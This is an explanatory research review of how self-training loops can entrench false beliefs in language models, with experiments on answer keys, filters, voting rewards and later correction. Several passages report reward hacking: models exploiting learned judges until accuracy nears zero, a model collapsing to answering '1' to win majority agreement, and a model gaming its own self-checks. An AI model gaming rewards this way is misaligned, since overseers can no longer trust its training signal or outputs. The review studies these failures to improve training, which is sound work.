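| Integer division rounds towards zero | −7 // 2 in Python | −3 | −4 | 41% |
| "The k-th smallest" counts from zero | The 2nd smallest of 3, 5 and 8 | 8 | 5 | 99–100% |
| "At most n" means "less than n" | How many of 4, 7 and 9 are at most 7? | 1 | 2 | 92% or 75% |

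The model already had the two beliefs about Python. Chauhan and colleagues implanted the two misreadings by fine-tuning it on worked examples and programs that contained them. They did this at two strengths, so the last row has two starting rates.

The loop resembles STaR, except that the model also writes the questions. In each round, the model receives 3,000 requests for tasks on various topics. For the beliefs about Python, it writes a short program, and the question asks what the program prints. For the misreadings, it writes a one-sentence specification and a program that implements it, but the question includes only the specification and the inputs. The model then attempts each task eight times. If between one and seven attempts match the answer key, the loop trains the model on up to two of the matching solutions. The trained model writes the tasks for the next round.

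### What the answer key can contradict

The versions of the loop differed mainly in the source of the answer key. For the beliefs about Python, the most reliable key came from running the program. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer after three rounds, on test questions where the belief leads to an error. Each cell gives the results of two runs.

| Answer key | Rounding | Integer division |
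|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Output from running the program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Model's predicted output, if running the program confirmed it | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
| Model's predicted output, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Control: no tasks on which the beliefs matter | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Running the code nearly eliminated both false answers. Without a check, the results varied, and only one of the four figures rose above its starting level. In the first round of one unchecked run, 60 tasks depended on the rounding rule. The model's predicted output, which served as the key, was correct for 22 of them, matched the false belief for 14 and was wrong in another way for 24. Because each key was a single prediction, some keys still taught the right rule. A majority vote would have concentrated the keys on the most common answer.

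The control runs give reason to be cautious about small experiments. One of them cut the rate of the false rounding answer from 61% to 37% without training on any task where the rounding rule mattered.

Running the model's own program did not help with the misreadings, because it shows what the program does but not whether the program follows the specification. In the first round with strong planting, the program counted only values below the limit in all 431 "at most" tasks that the researchers could check. A second version of the loop therefore took its key from a program that the original model wrote before the planting. The next table gives the share of samples with the true answer, then the share with the false one, after three rounds. The remaining samples contained other mistakes.

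| "At most n" | Before training | Key from the model's own program | Key from the original model's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% / 92% | 0% / 81% | 58% / 26% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% / 91% | 1% / 81% | 28% / 58% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% / 75% | 2% / 83% | 23% / 61% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% / 75% | 3% / 88% | 29% / 55% |

The model never learned the right reading when its own programs supplied the answer key. In the weakly planted runs, the false answer became more frequent, which is entrenchment in the first sense. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the model making fewer counting mistakes as it applied the same misreading. In the strongly planted runs, the false answer became less frequent, but other wrong answers replaced it.

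The original model's key worked in all four runs, but this case was unusually favourable because the researchers had planted the error themselves and so knew of a model that mostly lacked it. A developer trying to remove an unknown error would not know which model to trust. Even the original model counted from zero in 5% to 34% of the tasks that asked it to write a program for "the k-th smallest", depending on the run and the round.

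### When the filter discards the useful questions

A correct key has no effect if the filter removes the question. When none of the eight attempts matches the key, there is no correct solution to train on. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a question passes the filter is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − *p*⁸.

A model that gets a question right 39% of the time has a 98% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts. That chance falls to 22% if the model is right 3% of the time, and to 0.8% if it is right once in a thousand attempts. The more consistently a model gives the false answer, the less often it trains on a question that would expose the error.

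This happened with "the k-th smallest". In the first round with strong planting, the original model's key was right on 395 of the 428 tasks that the researchers could check, but only one task on this topic passed the filter. After six rounds, the share of samples with the false answer had fallen only from 100% to 96%. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when every attempt at a question fails, because they all get the same reward.

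More attempts would help, but a model that is right once in a thousand attempts needs about 700 to have a 50% chance of at least one correct answer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest using hints or demonstrations from another model instead, but did not test either. STaR's hints do get around the filter, but they may teach the model to argue backwards from a known answer.

Once a belief starts to weaken, correction can speed up. In the most successful "at most" run, the filter admitted 9 tasks in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114, and the true answer reached 88% of samples after six rounds. The same feedback that strengthens a majority answer was now strengthening the true one. This effect is hard to predict. The other strongly planted run began with more admitted tasks, 17, but made less progress. In one further run, the belief about "the k-th smallest" suddenly weakened after the model had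 trained on only eight tasks about it. The false answer fell to 61% of samples, and the researchers do not know why.

The loop can also stop producing tasks relevant to the false belief. In one run that used Python's output as the answer key, the number of tasks that depended on the rounding rule fell from 60 to 20 by the third round, and the number that depended on integer division fell from 128 to 24. These declines were part of a general loss of variety in the model's tasks.

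### One wrong rule for another

A model can stop giving a particular false answer without learning the true rule. Training with the original model's key made the model count correctly more often when the limit was in the list. But the model also increasingly counted too many values when the limit was not in the list, a case where the old misreading had still given the right count. In one solution, it included 17 among the prices that were at most 16.

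In the most successful run, such overcounting rose from 7% of samples to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. With greedy decoding, the model's correct answers on 50 test questions of this kind fell from 37 to 23. A test that covered only the original error would have shown nearly complete success.

The training tasks did little to rule this mistake out. Of 10,924 tasks about "at most", only four had a list that did not contain the limit itself. In the others, the model could get the right count either by including values equal to the limit or by counting up to the next value at or above it. The filter also accepted bad reasoning. Of 840 training solutions the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total.

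The model's arithmetic changed in similar ways. The remainder when −90 is divided by 9 (−90 % 9) is 0, but the model often answered 9. When the two numbers have different signs and do not divide evenly, Python's remainder is the one the model expected plus the divisor. The model seems to have learned to add the divisor whenever the signs differ. It made this mistake on 29–38% of samples after training with checked keys, compared with 10% before. The evidence on the cause is weaker here, because one control run also developed the habit. In one of the two runs that used Python's output as the key, the model also began rounding some numbers towards zero that it had previously rounded correctly.

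Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by requesting tasks in which the limit was missing from the list. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check from the model met this request, compared with 27% from the original model, so the failure came partly from the planting, which had used only lists containing the limit. Both models often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that the limit does not count. This makes the false count the right answer, so even a perfect key would match it. It is therefore still unknown whether training on the missing cases would prevent the overcounting.

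### Adding outside evidence to the vote

Many loops have no answer key and use a majority vote instead. The method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more votes to answers that pass an external check. A second model turns the calculation in each response into a Python program and runs it. If the output matches the response's answer, the response gets several votes, typically five, instead of one.

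With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 20.8% of AIME 2024 problems correctly, compared with 15.8% after training on ordinary votes. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain averages about 1.5 problems. About half of the gain remained when the second model judged the responses without running any code. The check changed 5% to 13% of the majority labels, depending on the benchmark.

For one Llama model, 59% of the right responses passed the check, and the other published figures imply that about 23% of the wrong ones did too. If a response that passes gets five votes and one that fails gets one, a right response gets 3.4 votes on average and a wrong one gets 1.9. The right answer should usually win if the leading wrong answer is less than about 1.75 times as common. The weighted vote would therefore overturn a false answer that leads by 61 to 39, but not one that leads by 90 to 10.

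When running code can settle a question, such as how Python rounds numbers, false answers should almost never pass the check. But each false answer would still count as one vote, so one that leads the right answer 90 to 10 would still win. Ignoring every response that fails the check would prevent this, but in practice it worked less well because the check also rejects many right answers.

The method improved results much more on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A small model solved 52% of them before training, 49% after training on ordinary votes and 79% after training with a logic solver checking the answers. The checking model still has to translate the puzzle correctly, and if it shares the trained model's misreading, the solver will confirm the wrong answer, just as the planted model's own programs did. When the checking model had very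 weak coding skills, the labels were less stable than with ordinary voting.

Other models are another source of evidence. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first studied which kinds of false reward do the most harm, by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Withholding a reward mostly weakens the push towards the right answer, while rewarding a mistake also pushes the model towards the mistake. A confident wrong majority produces mainly the more harmful kind of error. If 90 of 100 responses give the false answer and 10 give the true one, 90 are wrongly rewarded and only 10 miss a reward they deserved.

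Tan and colleagues therefore pool the answers of several models. If one model gives a false answer 80% of the time and two others give it 20% of the time, that answer's average share is 40%, and the true answer can be the most common. The method also makes rewards less all-or-nothing when the pooled answers disagree. It performed 6.2% better than the best method in which a single model rewarded itself, and 3.6% worse than training with gold labels. But if all three models give the false answer 80% of the time, its share stays at 80% after pooling. Chauhan and colleagues cite evidence that even models from different families make correlated errors.

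A model can also learn to exploit a judge from outside the loop. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with rewards from three separate models built to score reasoning. In each case, accuracy fell from about 53% to almost zero within 40 training steps. A program that compares a number with the right answer is harder to exploit than a model that judges whether the reasoning looks good.

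### Remedies that use only the model's own answers

One way to avoid wrong labels is to abstain when agreement is weak. This matters because common reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards within each group of responses. If a share *f* of the responses gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded response has the weight

√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

This is 3 when 10% of responses agree with the winning answer, 1 when half do and 0.33 when 90% do. A winning answer that few responses agree with therefore gets the strongest push per response, although it is the least reliable.

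The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was less certain than average while writing them. On the AIME 2025 problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% with this method and 2.6% with ordinary voting, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% and 16.8% respectively.

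Abstaining does not explain the whole gain, since without the penalties the smaller model scored 1.2%, slightly below its 1.9% before training. Abstaining can also leave a model too little to learn from. On a set of physics-based problems, where right answers often appeared in several equivalent forms, the smaller model did worse than with ordinary voting.

Strict voting rules do little against a false belief, because a false answer that leads by 61 to 39 already meets both of their conditions. If the false answer leads by 90 to 10, the true answer is also rare enough to be penalised when the model gives it with low confidence. The penalised answers in the experiments were almost always wrong, but most rare answers are wrong, so that average could easily hide cases where a true answer was penalised.

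A loop can instead reward each response by its answer's share of all the responses. Suppose 60% of responses give a false answer, 30% give the true one and 10% give another. The average error in the reward is 0.9 with a majority vote and 0.58 with shares. Tan and colleagues prove that share-based rewards have a smaller error whenever the true answer is the second most common. But the false answer still gets a reward of 0.6 and the true one only 0.3, so training still favors the false answer, though more slowly. In the earlier example, an ideal round with a majority vote multiplied the odds of the majority answer by 1.5. With shares, the odds of the false answer against the true one would grow by about 13% per round.

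Ye and colleagues use this kind of reward but exclude the final answer's tokens from the training update, so that the reward affects only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. They designed the method to prevent collapses in which a model gives every question the same answer.

Their majority-vote baseline collapsed in this way. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2. The model had begun to answer "1" to almost everything, which was correct for about 2.4% of the questions. In one response, it correctly worked out −5/3 and then wrote 1 as its answer. It was evidently easier to produce agreement by changing a few answer tokens than by changing the reasoning.

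Hiding the answer tokens prevented the collapse, and training remained stable for ten passes through the data. Reducing their influence to a quarter also worked. At half influence, the model deteriorated slowly, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model declined less under ordinary voting, from a peak of 79.8% to 75.1%, and finished at 80.3% with the answer tokens hidden.

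This is good evidence that the method prevents a model from settling on one answer for everything, but weaker evidence that it corrects particular false beliefs. Hiding the answer does not stop the reasoning behind a false answer from becoming more common. If a model writes in its reasoning that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1913 and then repeats the date as its answer, training still strengthens the statement in the reasoning. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems on which all eight initial attempts had failed, and the model eventually solved about 65% of them at least once. But that figure counts every later attempt, so repeated sampling alone would have raised it.

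A model can check its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one solution is 25 + 3 × 7. Two small Qwen models trained on 4,000 such puzzles and judged their own solutions. Both became more accurate than when trained with a reward for certainty. The accuracy of the self-assigned rewards fell at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%.

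It is not entirely clear whether the models in this experiment were trained using the right answers. He and colleagues write that the reward scores used a ground-truth function, which calculates each expression and compares it with the target. If that function supplied the training reward, the models were learning from an external check. But they also report a separate reward based on the model's own verdicts, which were often wrong, so they may have used the function only to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model.

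Self-checking also depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown suits the method because a model that struggles to find a solution can often still do the arithmetic needed to check one. A false belief about the calculation would affect both finding an answer and checking it, so a model that takes −7 // 2 to be −3 would probably approve that answer.

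## Is a self-trained model harder to correct afterwards?

If self-training leaves a model with a false belief, its developers can still try to correct it with gold labels. In theory, if self-training has made the false answer very probable, correcting it should take somewhat longer when training supplies the right answer, and much longer when training only rewards the right answer after the model produces it. In the closest experiment so far, a later round of gold labels worked as well on a self-trained model as on one trained with gold labels from the start. But that experiment measured overall accuracy, and nobody seems to have tested whether particular false beliefs are harder to correct after self-training.

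### Supplying the right answer or rewarding it

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *p*. Supervised training supplies the right answer and raises ln *p*, the log of its probability. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer raises the average reward, which is *p* itself. If training acts directly on the log odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), it pushes with a strength equal to the slope:

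d(ln *p*)/d*z* = 1 − *p* for supervision, and d*p*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*) for rewards.

When a model gives the right answer with probability *p* = 0.01, supervision pushes it toward that answer with a strength of 0.99, while rewards push it with a strength of 0.0099. Rewards have a weaker effect because the model almost never earns one.

Adding up the time needed at each step gives the total time to bring the right answer to 50%. If the false answer starts with odds *O*, this is

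1 + ln *O* − 1/*O* for supervision, and *O* + 2 ln *O* − 1/*O* for rewards.

The time grows roughly with the logarithm of the odds when training uses supervision, as the number of corrective notes did in the Harrow Bridge example. When training uses rewards, the time grows roughly in proportion to the odds.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms partly compensate by rescaling rewards within each group of responses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this multiplies the push by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which helps rare right answers, but less than supervision does. The table gives the resulting times in arbitrary units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

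| Right answer's starting probability | Supervision | Rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 | 63 |

If self-training had lowered the right answer's probability from 30% to 1%, correction would take about 4 times as long with supervision, 30 times as long with plain rewards and 11 times as long with rescaled rewards. As with the corrective notes, all the extra time comes from the false answer's higher odds.

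This idealisation leaves out the influence of other questions in the training set. It also assumes exact averages, whereas real reinforcement learning works from a few samples. With eight samples and *p* = 0.01, a right answer appears in only about 8% of groups, and the other groups provide no training signal. Supervision also has a practical difficulty, because a gold label for a mathematics problem is usually just the final answer and someone or something must still write the reasoning that leads to it.

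An image recognition experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* supports the general prediction. It compares supervised training with training on plain rewards, using the same classifier. Supervision improved the classifier steadily, while plain rewards made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, even with very many samples per image. However, the classifier started with little knowledge rather than with false beliefs.

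When there are more than two answers, partial credit for a wrong one can also delay learning the right one. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the best of three answers starts with a probability of 1%, another with 5% and the third with 94%. The best answer at first becomes even less probable, and training needs more than 7,000 steps to escape this trap. If the best answer instead starts at 5% and the 5% answer at 1%, training comes close to the best answer within 100 steps. The trap requires a wrong answer that earns partial credit. A judge could create it by giving plausible mistakes a middling score. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is the right answer's probability, so ideal training never lowers that probability.

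In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) propose giving more weight to responses that are both surprising and better than average as a remedy. They prove that, in a simple setting, escape time then grows only with the logarithm of the starting probability ratio. Their experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, so it is unclear how much the method would help a language model.

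Actual corrections don't always follow the formulas. Chauhan and colleagues implanted a misreading of "at most" and then corrected it. When correction began, the right answer was slightly rarer in the runs where the misreading was strongly implanted than in those where it was weakly implanted, but one of the strongly implanted runs made by far the most progress.

### Gold labels after self-training

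*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing correction after self-training. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles about working out who in a group always lies and who always tells the truth.

The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right if the model approved it at least 60% of the time and as wrong if the model rejected it at least 60% of the time, though some runs used other thresholds. Training then made the approved solutions more probable relative to the rejected ones. In rounds with gold labels, a program compared the solutions with the true answer instead. The table shows accuracy after a first round of training on puzzles with two or three people and a second round on puzzles with four or five. Where the second round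 used the model's own labels, the figures are for the best threshold.

| Labels in the first and second rounds | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.0% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own, then own | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Gold, then own | 80.3% | 53.7% | 22.9% | 48.0% |
| Own, then gold | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| Gold, then gold | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

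The self-trained model reached 53.3% accuracy after a round of gold labels, the same as the model that had used gold labels throughout. Without any gold labels, accuracy was 8.5 points lower.

The only hint of lasting harm is on the easiest puzzles, where the self-trained model scored 80.8% and the other model 84.2%. The self-trained model had labelled these puzzles itself, and the later gold labels covered only larger ones. In another experiment, the gold labels included the two- and three-person puzzles again. Accuracy on these reached 82.4% after one round of self-training and 85.0% after two, so any damage seems to have been easy to repair.

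However, this was a mild test, because three rounds of self-training barely changed the share of puzzles that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts (78.0% before, 78.8% after). Correction depended on the model still producing some right answers, since the gold labels were only used to sort solutions it had written itself. If all eight solutions to a puzzle were wrong, the model could learn nothing about that puzzle from the labels.

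Overall accuracy also cannot show whether particular false beliefs resisted correction. The test set has 800 puzzles, according to slides by Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues on the same work. Suppose 40 of them depended on a false belief that self-training had entrenched, and gold labels corrected 30 of these in an ordinary model but only 15 in the self-trained one. Overall accuracy would differ by 1.9 points, about the size of the standard deviations that Qi and colleagues report, and a small gain on the other puzzles could cancel it out.

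Developers with only a few gold labels also have to decide where to use them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ways of choosing which wrong pseudo-labels to correct during self-training. The best method picked questions where the gold label would most change the training signal for the model's responses. Training still collapsed with the other methods.

This way of choosing misses the most consistent false beliefs. If every response to a question gives the same false answer, the responses all get equal rewards under either label, so the gold label does not change the training signal. The question would then get the lowest possible priority, even though supervised training could still correct the belief.

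### When the right answer becomes rare

Right answers can become rare during self-training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training three small models on majority votes. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the share of samples with the right answer fell from 41.1% while the majority answers were still changing often to 3.3% once they had settled. By the idealised calculation, a fall of that size would make correction take about 7 times as long with supervision and about 25 times as long with plain rewards.

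The Llama model's average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though it became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model became less accurate on 13.8% of them, and Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them reliably, on only 0.8%. Many of the Llama model's losses must have been partial. Even a perfect score on all the other problems would have brought its accuracy only to 46.2%, so if both of its figures describe the same point in training, it still gave the right answer on at least 11% of its attempts at the problems where it got worse.

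Lin and colleagues call the loss irreversible, meaning that problems rarely recovered while training on majority votes continued. They did not try training on gold labels afterwards. Recovery is possible even under majority voting when the model trains on fresh questions. In a short run of this kind, Wilson and colleagues saw some wrong majority answers on test problems become right.

Preventing false beliefs from becoming entrenched may be easier than correcting them afterwards. Lin and colleagues designed a method that tracks how often each majority answer changes. While an answer is unsettled, the method weakens its reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested answer has settled, the method skips many updates on that problem. This cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the method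 would not protect a right answer that starts with only 10% of the votes.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) also found a benefit from keeping a model's responses varied. Under ordinary majority-vote training, the accuracy of the vote on AIME 2025 problems rose early and then levelled off, but it kept rising under a method that preserved this variety.

A loss of variety might also interfere with later reinforcement learning, even when the rewards are correct. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the same programming problems, then used reinforcement learning to reward code that passed its tests. Before reinforcement learning, the extra passes raised the share of correct single attempts from 15% to 19%. But during reinforcement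 learning, they lowered the highest chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds from 81% to 48%.

Aphale and Liu attribute this to the model's responses becoming too similar to learn from. At its worst point, the most heavily fine-tuned model succeeded on 2% of attempts. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight responses contain no success and provide no training signal. This may explain why the model failed to recover, but not why it got worse, because at its starting success rate of 19%, only about a fifth of groups would have lacked a signal.

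The effect was also smaller in a more thorough test at the end of training, where the least heavily fine-tuned model scored 60% and the most heavily fine-tuned scored 55%. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed no such decline. The reasoning in the fine-tuning data came from Google's Gemini, so this was not self-training. The results make it plausible that a self-training loop with many passes over the same answers could make later correction harder, but they don't show that it does.

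Lost variety can also return. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models at successive stages of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased the variety of responses on most tasks in one line, but reduced variety further in the other, which had more left at that stage.

### Corrections that do not last

A correction can work at first and then fail, as when people return to a confident error after forgetting the right answer. One reason this might happen in a model is that training on the truth does not necessarily remove the falsehood.

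Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They then rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer to open questions. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still tended to say yes, while also accepting the new one. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong.

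A model corrected in this way might state that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and also approve the claim that it opened in 1913. If the model judged its own answers in a training loop and occasionally produced the old date, it might accept that date and train on it again. Davidson and colleagues did not test such a loop, but their result suggests that a correction should include sentences that explicitly reject the false claim, and that researchers should test whether the model still accepts it.

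Further training on unrelated facts can also weaken a correction. In the same experiments, this training made the models much worse at producing the facts they had learned, while their ability to recognise those facts declined more slowly. If this also applies to corrected facts, a model could stop giving the new answer while still recognising the old one as correct.

Research on knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact by adjusting a model's parameters, points to a similar weakness. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive later training less well than facts from pre-training. It suggests this is because a model meets most facts in many different wordings during pre-training, whereas an edit often uses a single wording or changes only a few layers. A self-training loop can repeat a false answer through many different pieces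 of reasoning, so by the same logic a correction in one fixed wording might not last, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A model that loses a correction may make a new error instead of returning to its original one. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model whose answer researchers had changed from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further training, it answered "London". A study of relapse therefore has to record which answer the model gives, because a count of lost corrections would include new errors. The edits that survived in the 2025 paper tended to involve common words, such as "English" and "piano".

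*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) offers a simple measure of relapse, the amount of error that returns divided by the amount that the correction removed. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 1913 in 80% of samples before correction, 10% after correction and 31% after further, unrelated training. The relapse fraction is (31 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 0.3.

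The paper applies this measure to models trained to ignore misleading cues in a prompt and then fine-tuned on harmless data for 125 steps. For one method on a Llama model, the 95% confidence interval for the relapse fraction was −0.02 to 0.35 after allowing for changes in the original model, so the true figure could be zero or about a third. Following a misleading cue is also different from holding a false belief about a fact.

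AI agents can even undo a correction during a single task, with no further training. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, agents corrected an error and later undid the correction in 13 of 84 runs on one set of tasks, 4 of 58 on another and 1 of 26 on a third. When researchers made the correction for the agent and recorded it in the agent's history, the agent still undid it in 20 of 180 runs. These were errors in carrying out a task, which may have little to do with what the models believed.

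### Contrary evidence in conversation

Users usually correct a model by telling it that it is wrong. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested how the model's earlier reasoning affects this kind of correction. Ni took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered wrongly, then gave the model a note saying that another participant had given a different answer, which was the right one.

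With only the question and the note in the prompt, the model gave the right answer 80% of the time. This fell to 23% when the prompt also contained the model's earlier reasoning and wrong answer, but rose to 71% when the note explained why the right answer was correct. The earlier reasoning also hindered correction when the prompt attributed it to someone else, so the obstacle seems to be the argument itself rather than its attribution to the model.

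This is good evidence that self-generated reasoning can make a false answer harder to correct within a conversation, but it does not show that training on such reasoning has the same effect. Training might have this effect if it makes the model more likely to write out a familiar argument for the false answer before it addresses the note.

Ni also tested how often false notes changed correct answers, using questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening tests. Without a note, the model got about 1% of these wrong. A note that only asserted a false answer raised this to 11% when it appeared in the system message at the start of the prompt, and to 22% when it came after the answer options. A persuasive false argument placed before the question raised it to 67%. An argument can therefore change even very consistent answers, at least in this model. A true argument might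 correct a consistent false answer just as easily, but the experiment did not test this.

None of these results compares a self-trained model with the same model before self-training, and no published experiment seems to do so. It is therefore unknown whether self-training makes models less responsive to contrary evidence, or whether self-trained models correct their most confident errors most readily, as people often do. Researchers have challenged implanted beliefs in conversation, but those beliefs did not come from self-training. Comparing a self-trained model with a different model would not answer the question, because models vary so much in how readily they defer. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

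## How far does the comparison with human memory hold?

Similar behaviour in people and models is weak evidence of a shared cause, because they may repeat a falsehood for quite different reasons. This limits how far findings from psychology can make up for the lack of experiments on whether self-trained models resist correction. It also matters where the repetition takes place. A false claim can recur in a model's prompt, in notes that a program stores and shows to the model again, or in training text that changes the model's weights (its parameters). Self-training changes the weights, whereas many experiments inspired by human memory research involve only prompts or notes.

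### Repetition in prompts and notes

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether four small models show the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate familiar claims as truer. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated claim and three new ones for truth from 1 to 7. In other runs it rated importance, interest or sentiment, because a general preference for familiar things would raise those ratings too. The table, based on 336,000 ratings, shows how much higher repeated claims scored than new ones.

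| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see a genuine illusory truth effect in Gemma, a general preference for the familiar in Qwen, a small truth effect in Llama and no truth effect in GPT-5-nano. Even the Gemma result is less clear-cut than this suggests, because repetition raised its truth and importance ratings about equally, by nearly 0.9 points, for claims it would otherwise have rated as neutral. The surrounding posts also accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the claims. Since the four models showed four different patterns on the same task, the effect is probably not a general property of language models.

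Word lists that make people falsely remember a word that was not on the list have much less effect on models. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 accepted these missing words 11% of the time, compared with 5% for other unseen words. Two open models never accepted any of the missing words. People accept them about as often as words they studied, yet Cao and colleagues count the models' results as a similarity to human memory. The models recognised every studied word, presumably because the list was still in the prompt.

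An agent that keeps notes is a little more like a person, because it has to choose what to retain. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation. Each night, Zou altered up to 40% of the day's messages, either by inserting text from *Moby-Dick* or by replacing details with plausible but wrong ones, and the model then rewrote its notes from the altered transcript. At the end, it answered questions using only the notes.

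The *Moby-Dick* text made no consistent difference to recall, because the model identified it as out of place. Plausible wrong details lowered recall from 76% to 60%. Even when another message contained the right answer, the agent answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with 75% with unaltered transcripts.

Zou likens this to the misinformation effect. But witnesses in those experiments had seen the event themselves, while the model rewriting the notes saw only the altered transcript, which did not mark the original details as more reliable. Its instructions were also to keep the newer version when something had changed. A wrong detail in a later message could therefore replace a right one without any failure of memory, and a careful person with the same transcript and instructions might have made many of the same mistakes.

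Errors in a prompt can also persist without rehearsal. Liu removed the specific false details from earlier model-written articles, but outside material still supplied the false claims, and new articles repeated them about as often as before.

### Misleading posts in the training data

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested what happens when misleading text changes a model's weights. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over a range of matters, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

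In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts asserted that police had made arson arrests, compared with three after corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 13 or 18. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to how people remember the gist of something after forgetting the exact details.

The resemblance may come partly from the scoring, since a model can express the story in many ways but the number in only one. A follow-up experiment showed that the model could also learn the two parts separately. When the training text contained the false phrase "arrests for arson" but the true count of 24, 58% of answers still asserted arson arrests. When it contained the false count of 183 but described the charges correctly, 42% of answers repeated 183 and none mentioned arson arrests. Separate learning can explain how the story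 survives when the number is lost, even if models don't store gist and detail as people do.

A model can also repeat a falsehood without using it much. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. But when they played a game in which a fixed rule picked a city from their yes-or-no answers, the false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 2 to 14 percentage points. A test of recall alone would therefore overstate how far the models believed the claim. The training text came from outside the models, so the training resembles reading a falsehood repeatedly more than rehearsing one's own error.

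### What is rehearsed

If the comparison holds, a model should grow more confident when it trains on its own answers, even if nobody selects them, just as people grow more confident in errors they repeat. The experiments by Sumit and colleagues support this only when training repeats or truncates the samples. Training twice on the same sampled answer is probably the closest match to human rehearsal.

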